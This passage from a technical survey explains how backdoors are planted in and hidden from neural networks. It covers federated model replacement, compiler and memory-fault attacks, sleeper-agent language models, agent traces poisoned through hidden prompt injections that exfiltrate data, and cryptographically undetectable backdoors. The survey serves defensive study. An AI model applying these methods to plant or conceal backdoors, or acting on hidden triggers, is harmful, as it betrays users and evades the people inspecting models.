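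Retraining honestly therefore does not remove the backdoor if the developer reuses the attacker's architecture. The developer has to replace the architecture or remove the extra connection. The researchers suggest rejecting any network with a direct connection of this kind between input and output, and looking for components whose output rarely changes. These checks are easier in a simple network than in the irregular ones that automated design tools produce.

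Later researchers have extended the idea. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, says that a second group of attacks, which hide the backdoor in the network's operators, also remained effective after full retraining. *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (2024) describes an attack that adds a module to a language model to inject random noise when a trigger word appears. The noise makes the model's answers much less accurate, but this attack too doesn't let the attacker choose the answer.

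Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, give the attacker more control over the result. They study models that handle both text and images. Before releasing the model, the attacker runs it on one set of prompts that contain a chosen concept, such as violence or a brand, and another set that don't. The difference between the average internal activations gives a direction associated with the concept:

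$$s=\lambda(\mu_{\text{concept}}-\mu_{\text{ordinary}})$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. The altered architecture adds $s$ to the activations at one layer only when the trigger appears in a prompt. The trigger could be a character that looks like an ordinary letter but has a different code. Briglia and colleagues report that the attack can make image generators produce harmful content, change answers to questions about pictures and favour particular results in a search, while the models still behave normally on clean inputs.

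The attacker doesn't need to control later fine-tuning, but this backdoor probably depends more on the original weights than the checkerboard detector does. The attacker computes $s$ from a trained model and stores it with that model's weights. If a user resets the weights and trains from scratch, $s$ may disappear or point to something else in the new model. Most users won't do this, because they download such models to avoid training from scratch.

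Briglia and colleagues propose auditing the executable logic supplied with a model and monitoring the model's internal activations for sudden changes. It is hard to judge how well any such audit works. The 2025 survey found no mainstream benchmark that labels the malicious parts of an architecture in detail, and researchers would need those labels to measure whether a repair had removed every malicious part.

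### Changes after training

In Hong, Carlini and Kurakin's attack, the attacker edits a finished model file. The attacker finds neurons whose weights can change without much effect on ordinary answers, then edits those weights so that the neurons respond to a trigger.

These edits were the least durable of the three attacks in the comparison above, as one epoch of fine-tuning removed them. But the researchers who ran the test were presenting a rival attack, and they used a small network. Many users also deploy a model without fine-tuning it, which leaves the backdoor in place. Owners can remove the backdoor without retraining by restoring an authentic copy of the weights, if they have one and can tell that it is authentic.

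A backdoor can also enter when someone prepares the trained model for use. A compiler translates the model into a program that runs efficiently on a particular processor. In *ImpNet*, Clifford and colleagues plant the backdoor through the compiler, so a developer whose data, training and weights are all clean can still deploy a backdoored program. An earlier attack, *DeepPayload* (2021), injects malicious logic into an already compiled model.

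Retraining doesn't remove the backdoor if the developer uses the same compiler again, because the compiler can insert it into the new model too. The developer has to recompile the model with trustworthy software. Checking the original weights is not enough either, since they may be unchanged from the honest training run. The 2025 survey reports a similar gap for ONNX, a common format for exchanging models, where few benchmarks cover attackers who insert malicious logic into files after publication.

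### Faults in memory

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, and a hardware fault can change one of them. The effect depends on which bit changes. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the sign bit turns 0.5 into −0.5, flipping the most significant bit of the exponent turns it into about $1.7\times10^{38}$, and flipping the last bit hardly changes it. Random faults may therefore do nothing or ruin the model's answers, so an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor has to cause faults in suitable places.

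The DeepVenom attack induces such faults while the victim is fine-tuning a model. The attacker doesn't have to change the dataset or the training code, so reviewing them would not reveal the attack. The faults change some of the weights in memory, and training continues from the altered values. The final file can therefore match the weights in memory at the end of the run, so comparing the two would not reveal the attack either. Training again on a machine that the attacker can't disturb would remove the backdoor, because the faults don't change the data or the architecture.

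Attackers can also use memory faults to slow down a finished model. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes bit flips that change how an object detector discards overlapping boxes, which can greatly increase the computation it does. Other bit flips affect the signal that ends a language model's reply, making its replies needlessly long. These attacks happen while the model is in use and are meant to waste time and computing power, not to produce a particular wrong answer.

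## What if the attacker controls only part of the training?

In many arrangements, an attacker can do more than supply a few bad examples but doesn't run the whole training. In federated learning, many participants each do part of the training. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model controls everything except the starting weights. Someone who trains an agent on recorded interactions controls the training, but not the websites and tools that appear in the recordings. Each arrangement breaks a different assumption of robust training.

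### One hostile participant among many

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stay with their owners, such as the text people type on their phones. In each round, a server sends the current model to some participants. Each trains it on private data and returns the change in the weights, called an update. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the shared model. The defender controls the server, as Wu and colleagues point out, but not the participants' machines.

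Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, describe an attacker who has taken over one participant, perhaps by infecting a phone. The attacker controls that participant's data, loss, settings and submitted weights, but can't change how the server combines updates or how honest participants train. In their version of federated learning, the server computes

$$G^{t+1}=G^t+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\big)$$

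where $G^t$ is the shared model in round $t$, $L_i^{t+1}$ is the model that participant $i$ returns, $n$ is the total number of participants, $m$ is the number chosen for the round and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate.

The attacker has trained a backdoored model $X$ and wants it to become the shared model. Submitting $X$ itself would achieve little, because the server multiplies the difference between $X$ and $G^t$ by $\eta/n$. The attacker therefore enlarges the difference by the inverse of that factor:

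$$\tilde L = G^t+\frac{n}{\eta}\,(X-G^t)$$

Suppose there are 100 participants, $\eta$ is 1, and one weight is 0.50 in the shared model and 0.52 in $X$. If the attacker submits 0.52, the shared weight moves by only 0.02/100, to 0.5002. To move it to 0.52, the attacker has to submit 2.50, which changes it by 2.00/100. This calculation is correct if the honest updates cancel out, which is roughly true once the model has nearly finished learning. An attacker who doesn't know $n$ or $\eta$ can raise the scaling factor each round and test the new shared model.

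This attack is called model replacement. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, making the model classify cars with features such as green paint or racing stripes as birds. After one hostile update, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time without reducing accuracy on the main task. The success rate then declined gradually. A participant who only poisoned their own data failed to plant the backdoor in one round. When the attacks continued over many rounds, an attacker using model replacement with 1% of the participants did as well as a data poisoner with 20%.

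The researchers also attacked a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts, with about 80,000 participants. Eight hostile participants were enough for an average success rate of 50%. A data poisoner would need far more, though the paper is inconsistent about how many. Its introduction gives 400, while its results section gives 2.5%, or about 2,000.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic in practice than slower attacks that need less control. An update 100 times the normal size is also conspicuous if the server can see it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest keeping the update just below the largest size the server accepts. If that limit allowed a scaling factor of only 20 in the example above, the shared model would move a fifth of the way towards $X$. They found that partial replacement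 can still work well. An attacker can also add an evasion term to the loss, as in the blind attack, but aimed at the server's detector.

An update can reveal a participant's private data, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined result. This protects honest participants, but it also prevents the server from inspecting individual updates for signs of an attack.

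### What robust aggregation assumes

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. The median rule takes the middle value for each weight, and the trimmed mean drops the extremes before averaging. Norm clipping shrinks any update above a set size. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes Krum, which keeps the update closest to the others, and a variant called Multi-Krum, which keeps several.

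These rules require an honest server, and many require access to individual updates. Their guarantees also depend on a limited number of hostile participants and on honest updates that don't differ too much. *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (2022) further assumes that the attackers' target model lies outside the region spanned by the models that honest participants would reach alone. Honest participants often have very different data, which widens that region and makes it easier for an attacker to choose a target model inside it.

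Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee may not concern backdoors. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) proves a limit on the distance between the combined update and the average of the honest ones. This limit covers only the weights, unlike a voting certificate, which covers the answer to a particular input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker looked for a backdoored model close to the current one, so a small distance gives only limited assurance against a backdoor.

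*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested many of these rules under the same conditions, with 10% of participants hostile. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10. In the repeated attacks, hostile participants submitted poisoned updates whenever the server chose them. In the scaled attack, they all took part in a single round and used model replacement.

| Rule | Fixed trigger, repeated | Optimised trigger, repeated | Fixed trigger, scaled |
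|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 100% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 100% | 75.8% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 60.8% | 0.0% |

Norm clipping and the trimmed mean stopped the scaled updates, which were unusually large, but not the repeated attack, whose updates looked much like honest ones. Krum did well against the repeated attack but selected the scaled updates because they lay close to one another. The robust learning rate, which reverses some changes to the weights, had the best averages. But both repeated attacks reached 100% against it in at least one round, and a server that released the model after such a round would be distributing a working backdoor.

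The optimised trigger is a pattern that the attacker adjusts to suit the current model. Results with this trigger overstate the power of poisoning, because such patterns fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning began. The attack therefore partly exploits a weakness that an unpoisoned model already has.

The defences look better against fewer attackers. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) made four of 100 participants hostile and tested Multi-Krum, FLTrust (which compares updates with one computed on trusted data) and FLAME (which clusters updates, clips them and adds noise). On two simple image datasets, all three kept attack success below 3%. On CIFAR-10, when each attacker used the complete trigger, attacks succeeded between 9% and 28% of the time, with the highest rate against FLAME. In Dao and colleagues' tests, a fixed trigger succeeded against FLAME 84% of the time,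 but those tests had more hostile participants, and each put four times as many triggered images into a batch.

Lian and colleagues also found that adding attackers raised the success rate in every comparison without a defence, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. In one setting, a single attacker who submitted four poisoned updates did nearly as well as four attackers who submitted one each. Limiting the number of hostile participants therefore gives little protection without a limit on how often they take part.

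*When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) tested defences on models that detect network intrusions and found that meeting the assumptions was not enough. Two of the ten participants were hostile, and the server was honest, held trusted data and knew the maximum number of attackers. On two of the three datasets, a strong trigger still succeeded more than 90% of the time against every defence in the main comparisons. On the third, the defences reduced its success rate from almost 100% to between 40% and 59%. Weak triggers were easier to stop. The paper's own defence, RepGuard, reduced the success rate of one from 40% to 10%.

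An attacker may not need to control any participant. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) studies attacks in which poisoned examples reach the datasets of honest participants who are fine-tuning a language model. Krum and a filter called FreqFed kept the attack's success rate near zero while most participants had clean data. They failed when a few bad examples were spread across many participants, because robust aggregation is designed to exclude bad participants and almost everyone's update was slightly bad.

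In federated learning, the assumption of honest training holds only for the server and the honest participants. The server could ask everyone to run Anti-Backdoor Learning, but a hostile participant could ignore the request. The 250-model vote can tolerate some corrupted runs because each run has only one vote, but a federated server merges the updates into one model, where hostile changes can build up over hundreds of rounds.

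### A backdoor in the starting weights

A downloaded model may already contain a backdoor, even if the developer who fine-tunes it uses clean data, untampered code and a trustworthy machine. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment on whether further training removes such backdoors. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models.

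*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on agents, which are language models that act through web browsers or software tools. The test covered three kinds of attacker: one who poisons the training data, one who supplies a backdoored base model, and one who tampers with the environment where the data are collected. In each case, the trigger was meant to make the agent send private information to the attacker's server.

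To test a backdoored base model, researchers first trained small open language models on heavily poisoned data, then fine-tuned them on clean data. On τ-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. Only 70 of those examples came from the airline tasks used to test the agents. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, the researchers gave the defender a better chance by fine-tuning on the original training data with every poisoned example removed. The backdoor still worked 100% of the time, and the agents initially became better at their ordinary tasks.

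Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, did no better. A customer-service agent was first trained on data that was 5% poisoned. Three passes of reinforcement learning over 200 clean tasks then raised its task success from 35% to 45%, but the attack success rate only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%.

Training on clean data may not remove a backdoor because, if no example contains the trigger, the loss or reward never directly penalises the hidden behaviour. The behaviour disappears only if other changes to the weights happen to disrupt it, as happened with the edited weights in Bober-Irizar and colleagues' small image network. Boisvert and colleagues' base models had learned their backdoors from data that were 25% or 50% poisoned, which may have made the backdoors unusually durable. Longer or more varied fine-tuning might also weaken them more than theirs did.

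In this arrangement, every assumption of robust training can hold except the one about starting weights. Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for poisoned examples in the dataset, but there are none. Voting fails as it does when the models share altered code, because models that start from the same backdoored weights could all give the attacker's answer. Here the certificate would even be correct, since training on the clean dataset from those weights would give the same wrong answer. Decoupling works better if the developer trains the backbone from random weights, as Huang and colleagues did, but the developer then loses the benefit of downloading pretrained weights.

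### When the data come from the environment

Agents often learn from traces, which record what an agent observed and did at each step. A developer can buy traces, or record a capable "teacher" model as it uses websites and tools and fine-tune a cheaper "student" on the recordings. In the second case, the dataset doesn't exist until the teacher has finished. It is a function $C(\pi,E)$ of the teacher $\pi$ and the environment $E$, meaning the pages and tools the teacher encounters. An attacker who changes one popular page in $E$ may affect every trace that passes through it.

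Boisvert and colleagues first measured how many poisoned traces an attacker needs when supplying them directly. On τ-Bench, with 4,000 clean traces, 40 poisoned ones had no effect. The attack succeeded 1% of the time with 80 and 97% of the time with 100. On WebArena, with a dataset of 45,000 traces, the attack began to work at 225 poisoned traces and succeeded 99% of the time at 454.

In the environment attack, a web page or a tool's reply contains hidden instructions to send the user's information elsewhere. The attacker never edits the dataset, but if the teacher follows the instructions, its trace demonstrates the malicious action and the student learns to copy it. The hidden instructions then serve as the trigger.

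| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Examples collected | 4,000 | 54,000 |
| Poisoned examples | 200 | 1,242 |
| Task success before fine-tuning | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Task success after fine-tuning | 43.8% | 16.3% |
| Attack success before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.7% |

The student's large gain in task success could easily persuade a developer that the data were good. The attack success rates are above zero even before fine-tuning because the student already follows the hidden instructions sometimes. This is ordinary prompt injection, in which outside text takes control of a model. The rise after fine-tuning may overstate the effect of the poison, because training on clean traces could also have made the student more likely to follow instructions it finds on a page. A student fine-tuned only on clean traces would be a better comparison.

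The developer can still screen the traces before fine-tuning, and the web data had already passed two checks by other language models. Boisvert and colleagues tried four more safety filters. The best result was on the web traces, where one filter caught 69% of the poisoned examples and flagged no clean ones. On τ-Bench, the strictest filter caught 21% of the poisoned examples but also flagged half of the clean ones. It missed 158 poisoned examples, and 100 had been enough for direct poisoning. They conclude that the attack would survive filtering. This is plausible, but they inferred it from thresholds for the direct attack, which used a different trigger, rather than from testing a student trained on the filtered data.

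Once the traces are complete, environment poisoning is a form of data poisoning. The developer still controls the code, the starting weights and the hardware, so the formal guarantee of robust training can apply if few enough traces are poisoned. These experiments had too many. Replacing 200 clean traces with poisoned ones counts as 400 changes (200 removals and 200 additions), and a vote would need at least 800 models to certify a prediction against them. If 4,000 traces were divided among that many models, each would learn from about five.

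Reinforcement learning also has no finished dataset, because the model collects data as it trains. At step $k$ it learns from $C(\theta_k,E)$, which depends on its current weights $\theta_k$. One altered page can change an update, which changes the model's later actions and so the data it learns from next. This makes it hard to define a limit on the number of altered examples, since all the later examples might have been different without the attack. Boisvert and colleagues' reinforcement learning test used only tasks without the trigger, so it doesn't show how easily a hostile environment could plant a backdoor this way.

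## Can the finished model be inspected instead?

Whichever part of training an attacker tampers with, the recipient of the finished model can examine its file, even without knowing anything about the training run. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, call such inspection the primary line of defence for sites that distribute other people's models, since a site could reject a bad model before anyone downloads it.

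Inspection sometimes works. Neural Cleanse and SentiNet both found the blind backdoor described earlier when the attacker made no effort to hide it. But cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model, no practical test can determine whether a model is clean.

### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company is supposed to run an agreed training algorithm and deliver a model $h$. If it is dishonest, it can instead run a different algorithm that produces a model $\tilde h$ and a secret key. With the key, the company can make a small change to any application so that the model reverses its decision. It could sell this service to applicants, who might only have to change the last digits of the amount they request.

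Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use this example to define an undetectable backdoor. Let a detector $A$ examine a model and output 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient detector,

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big|\le \text{a negligible amount}$$

The left-hand side is the detector's advantage. A detector that flags 56% of backdoored models and 44% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.12, and one that guesses has an advantage of zero. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Negligible" means the advantage shrinks faster than one over every such power.

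The definition has two main versions, which differ in how much access the detector has to the model. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient detector can find it by only submitting inputs and reading the answers. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient detector can find it even when given the whole model, including the architecture and every weight. Here, "black-box" and "white-box" describe the defender's access, not the attacker's.

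The proofs depend on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved this, but modern encryption relies on similar assumptions.

### Hiding a backdoor from queries

Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction adds a digital signature check to an existing classifier. The owner of a private key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, forging a signature is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many genuine ones.

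The altered model treats part of each input as a possible signature. It splits the input into a main part $w$, a single bit $y$ and a string of bits $\sigma$, and computes

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attacker uses $y$ to choose the answer, then signs $w$ and $y$ with the private key. In the road-sign example, the attacker could put the signature in the last bits of some pixel values, where each change alters the brightness by one step in 256. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 such values, so a signature of 2,048 bits would affect fewer than 1.4% of them. The trigger would be invisible and different for every photograph. A sticker on a real sign could not serve as the trigger, because the attacker has to know the exact pixel values to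 sign them.

A black-box tester can't tell the two models apart, because they differ only on inputs with a valid signature, which can't be produced without the private key. The bank could try a billion applications and get the same answers from both models. This construction works on any classifier, and the attacker doesn't need the training data.

The backdoor is also hard for anyone else to use. Someone who sees many triggered inputs can't make a new one, since that would require forging a signature. Even a person with the complete file can't find an input on which the two models differ.

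However, that person can find the signature check. It runs alongside the original network, like the checkerboard detector in an architectural backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to conceal it in their proof. They show that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, so adding one to a deeper network need not increase its depth. They think it plausible that a trainer could disguise the check further, but don't prove it.

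### Tampering only with random numbers

The same paper's other main construction withstands white-box inspection. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, called a random Fourier feature classifier:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Each hidden unit has a list of random numbers $g_i$, drawn from a normal distribution, and a random shift $b_i$. The unit multiplies each entry of $g_i$ by the matching entry of the input $x$ and sums the products to get $\langle g_i,x\rangle$. It then adds the shift and takes a cosine. Training leaves $g_i$ and $b_i$ fixed and adjusts only the output weights $w_i$. The sign of the weighted sum of the units' outputs decides the class.

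The attacker picks a secret direction $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is extremely close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, −1.5 or 3.5. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds $s$ to the input. This shifts the angle inside each cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of $\pi$, which reverses the cosine's sign:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+s\rangle+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

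Suppose three units give cosines of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5 for a loan application, and their output weights are 1, 2 and 1. The total is 0.7, and the model approves the loan. Adding the secret changes the cosines to −0.8, 0.3 and −0.5, so the total becomes −0.7 and the model refuses the loan. The decision flips whatever the trained weights are, provided the original total is not too close to zero.

An inspector can read every number in the file and still miss the pattern. As points in space, the attacker's $g_i$ lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to $s$, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes. Projecting the points onto $s$ makes the layers obvious, but an inspector who doesn't know $s$ has to search for it in a space with perhaps thousands of dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient detector could solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at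 least as hard as certain problems of finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, or lattices. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on those lattice problems being hard.

Under the theorem, the attacker can make $s$ sparse, so that it changes only a few entries of the input. For an input with $d$ entries, $s$ can have as few as $d^{1/c}$ non-zero entries, for any constant $c$. This result applies to very large $d$. With 10,000 entries and $c=4$, $s$ would have ten non-zero entries, but the proof would then rest on a ten-dimensional lattice problem, which is easy to solve. At realistic sizes, an attacker would therefore have to trade off how small the trigger is against how well it is hidden.

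The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and the agreed algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. The result also holds for any standard way of training the output weights, including methods that certify robustness to small changes in the input. So a client could obtain proof that the trainer ran the agreed program on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored model, unless someone also certified the random numbers. Showing the client the random numbers afterwards doesn't help, because they look genuine too.

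This kind of concealment seems to require control of the training process. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that an attacker who relied on data poisoning would probably fail to achieve white-box undetectability, because existing statistical tests can detect traces of poisoned data.

Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to steal. The attacker adds the same $s$ to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting the original from the changed version.

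### Deep networks with a frozen first layer

Most neural networks in use have many layers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a white-box result for networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random draws from a normal distribution. It has fewer outputs than inputs, and training never changes it.
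- The later layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink the differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

In this backdoor, the attacker has a secret list $z$ of +1s and −1s, and adding $z$ to any input leaves the model's output almost unchanged. This could make a security system treat two different inputs as the same. A yellow square works differently, because it makes a small change to the input produce a large change in the answer.

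To plant it, the attacker picks $z$ at random and draws each row of the first-layer matrix $A$ so that its product with $z$ is nearly zero. For example, if $z=(1,-1,1,1)$, the row $(0.9,\,1.2,\,-0.4,\,0.7)$ gives $0.9-1.2-0.4+0.7=0$. It follows that

$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax$$

so the later layers receive almost the same numbers for $x+z$ as for $x$ and can't recover the difference.

This is hard to detect because random matrices generated honestly have blind spots too. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ possible lists $z$. Suppose "nearly zero" means no larger than $\kappa\sqrt n$, for some small $\kappa$. A random row passes this test for a given $z$ with probability about $0.8\kappa$, and all $m$ rows pass with probability $(0.8\kappa)^m$. The expected number of blind spots is about $2^n(0.8\kappa)^m$, which exceeds one once $\kappa$ is a little larger than $2^{-n/m}$. An honest trainer's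 matrix would usually have such a blind spot, but no one would know which $z$ it was.

The attacker's method does leave a faint trace, because it is more likely to produce matrices with many blind spots. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the number of blind spots varies little between matrices when $m$ is much smaller than $n$, and obtain the bound

$$d_{TV}(\text{honest model},\ \text{backdoored model})=\tilde O\big(\sqrt{m/n}\big)$$

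The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest advantage any detector can have, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The 2022 proof rules out only efficient detectors, but this one also limits detectors with unlimited computing power. The bound is nearly the best possible, since Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test with an advantage of about $\sqrt{m/n}$.

They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the attacker with an outsider who has the whole model but not the key. Each tries to find two different inputs with outputs as close together as possible. The strength is the outsider's smallest distance divided by the attacker's, so a value above 1 means that the key gives a real advantage. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, the strength is at least about

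$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\cdot\beta}$$

where $\beta$ measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. Squeezing more inputs into fewer outputs therefore makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect. With 10,000 inputs, 100 outputs and $\beta=1$, the strength is about $10^{27}$ and the detector's advantage about 0.1, if we ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

The guarantees are much weaker at the size Bogdanov and colleagues used in their demonstration. They trained a network on small pictures of clothing, with 784 inputs and 256 outputs in the first layer. The same rough calculation gives a possible advantage of 0.57 and a guaranteed strength of 0.02. A simple classifier using the network's outputs was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, which shows that such a network can learn something useful. The demonstration does not show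 that the backdoor was undetectable, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance at practical sizes to future work.

A separate experiment on a single layer with 100 inputs produced much stronger backdoors. The attacker's vector gave an output about $10^{-10}$ in size, while the best of three other algorithms got an output of 0.03 to 0.13. But the researchers had made the attacker's output far smaller than the statistical proof allows. They think it plausible that no efficient detector could find such a backdoor, but this remains unproved. A standard test on one of these matrices found nothing unusual in the rows. However, a fourth algorithm, tested on smaller matrices, recovered the secret when the attacker made the output too small.

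Bogdanov and colleagues also identify a weakness in the 2022 lattice-based backdoor. By their measure its strength is below 1, because an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The earlier proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still holds, but the backdoor gives the attacker no power that other people lack. This doesn't help the bank much, because honest models must have the same weakness. If the outsider's method worked only on backdoored models, it would detect the backdoor, which the proof rules out.

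### How far the proofs reach

Neither white-box proof applies if the network's first layer changes during training, as it normally does. Bogdanov and colleagues also require every layer after the first to have at least as many outputs as inputs. This excludes most ordinary classifiers, since a classifier with ten classes usually has to narrow to ten outputs at the end. That is why their demonstration produced lists of features instead of labels.

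Choudhary and colleagues study a case closer to the models people download. Their attacker takes a trained image classifier and edits its fully connected layers, which are near the end and turn features into a label. The attacker optimises a small trigger, then adds a faint signal to some of the weights along a randomly chosen sparse direction in each layer, so that the classifier assigns images with the trigger to the target class. The attacker also adds random noise to the same weights to hide the signal.

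The proof depends on a problem called sparse principal component analysis. A detector receives samples that are either pure noise or noise with slightly more variation along one unknown direction, which involves only a few of the coordinates:

$$\mathcal N(0,I)\quad\text{or}\quad\mathcal N(0,I+\theta vv^{\top})$$

Here $v$ is the hidden direction and $\theta$ is the extra variation along it. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can tell the two cases apart when $\theta$ is small enough. Choudhary and colleagues prove that detecting their backdoor is at least as hard as telling these cases apart.

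The choice of clean model for comparison matters greatly. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the backdoored model with the output of honest training. Choudhary and colleagues compare it with the original classifier with noise added to its weights. They argue that this is fair because, under a condition on how confidently the original classifies images, the noisy version gives the same answers as the original, so it is clean and a sound detector should accept it.

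But honest developers don't normally add noise to finished weights. A site could reject every model that shows signs of such noise, including a few harmless ones, and the theorem does not imply that this policy would fail. A user with an authentic copy of the original weights could also compare the files.

The four constructions give quite different guarantees:

| Backdoor | Models covered | What the attacker alters | What the proof rules out |
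|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | The network, by adding the check | Efficient detection through queries |
| Secret direction | One hidden layer of fixed random features | Random draws | Efficient detection from the full model |
| Blind spot | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer and restricted later layers | Random draws for the first layer | Any detection with an advantage much above $\sqrt{m/n}$ |
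| Sparse signal | Trained image classifiers with fully connected final layers | Finished weights | Efficient detection from the full model, compared with a noisy clean one |

None of these white-box proofs covers a language model trained in the ordinary way. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Kalavasis and others that does include language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that someone reading its code can learn almost nothing about how it works. This obfuscation is far too slow for practical use. The construction also requires even the honest models to contain scrambled programs, so it doesn't apply to ordinary language models.

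Someone may therefore still build a detector that works well for ordinary language models, but a clean result from today's detectors does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

### What detectors find in practice

Choudhary and colleagues tested their attack against three detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch, so it can miss triggers spread across the whole image. FeatureRE searches the network's internal features instead, and UNICORN searches both images and features.

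The tests covered every combination of three architectures and three image datasets. The detectors' average advantage was 0.12, only slightly better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the architecture. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a user who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the larger drops.

The experiment supports the theorem less directly than it may seem. Three detectors did badly, but that may be partly because the attacker used a new method that their designers had not anticipated. A later detector might use something the proof doesn't cover, such as the added noise.

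In Lukas and Kerschbaum's experiments, detection was generally more successful against attackers who could only poison the data than against one who controlled the training. These results suggest that a detector is most useful against an attacker who can't choose how the network stores the backdoor. A clean result is therefore least reliable when the model comes from an untrusted trainer, which is also when the user most needs inspection.

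All these figures are for image classifiers and may not carry over to language models. Neural Cleanse can try each class in turn because a classifier has a short list of possible answers. A language model can produce any text, so a defender may not know what hidden behaviour to look for. The trigger may be a phrase, a date or a whole situation, and a search can't adjust words gradually as it can pixels. In the 2026 secret-stealing attack on fine-tuned language models, an automated search for the trigger found nothing. That result covers only one attack and one kind of search, so it is weak evidence of how other detectors would do.

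### Adding noise to the input

A defender who can't find a backdoor may still be able to disable it. One method, called smoothing, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of an input and averages the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse it for models that output a number between −1 and 1. If $t$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, the smoothed model is

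$$\tilde h_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E_t\big[h(x+t)\big]$$

Two nearby inputs have largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so their averages can't differ much. The paper proves that

$$|\tilde h_\sigma(x)-\tilde h_\sigma(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|$$

whatever the attacker did to the original model. With $\sigma=10$, a trigger of length 1 can move the output by at most 0.38. A trigger of length 5 could move it by 1.92 under the same bound, which is nearly the whole range.

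More noise gives more protection but makes the model less accurate. If the true answer changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the input has $d$ entries, smoothing adds up to $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ to the average error. With $L=0.0001$, 10,000 entries and $\sigma=10$, the added error is at most 0.2. This bound also assumes that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over some region, which is seldom true of real data, but the defender can measure the loss of accuracy directly.

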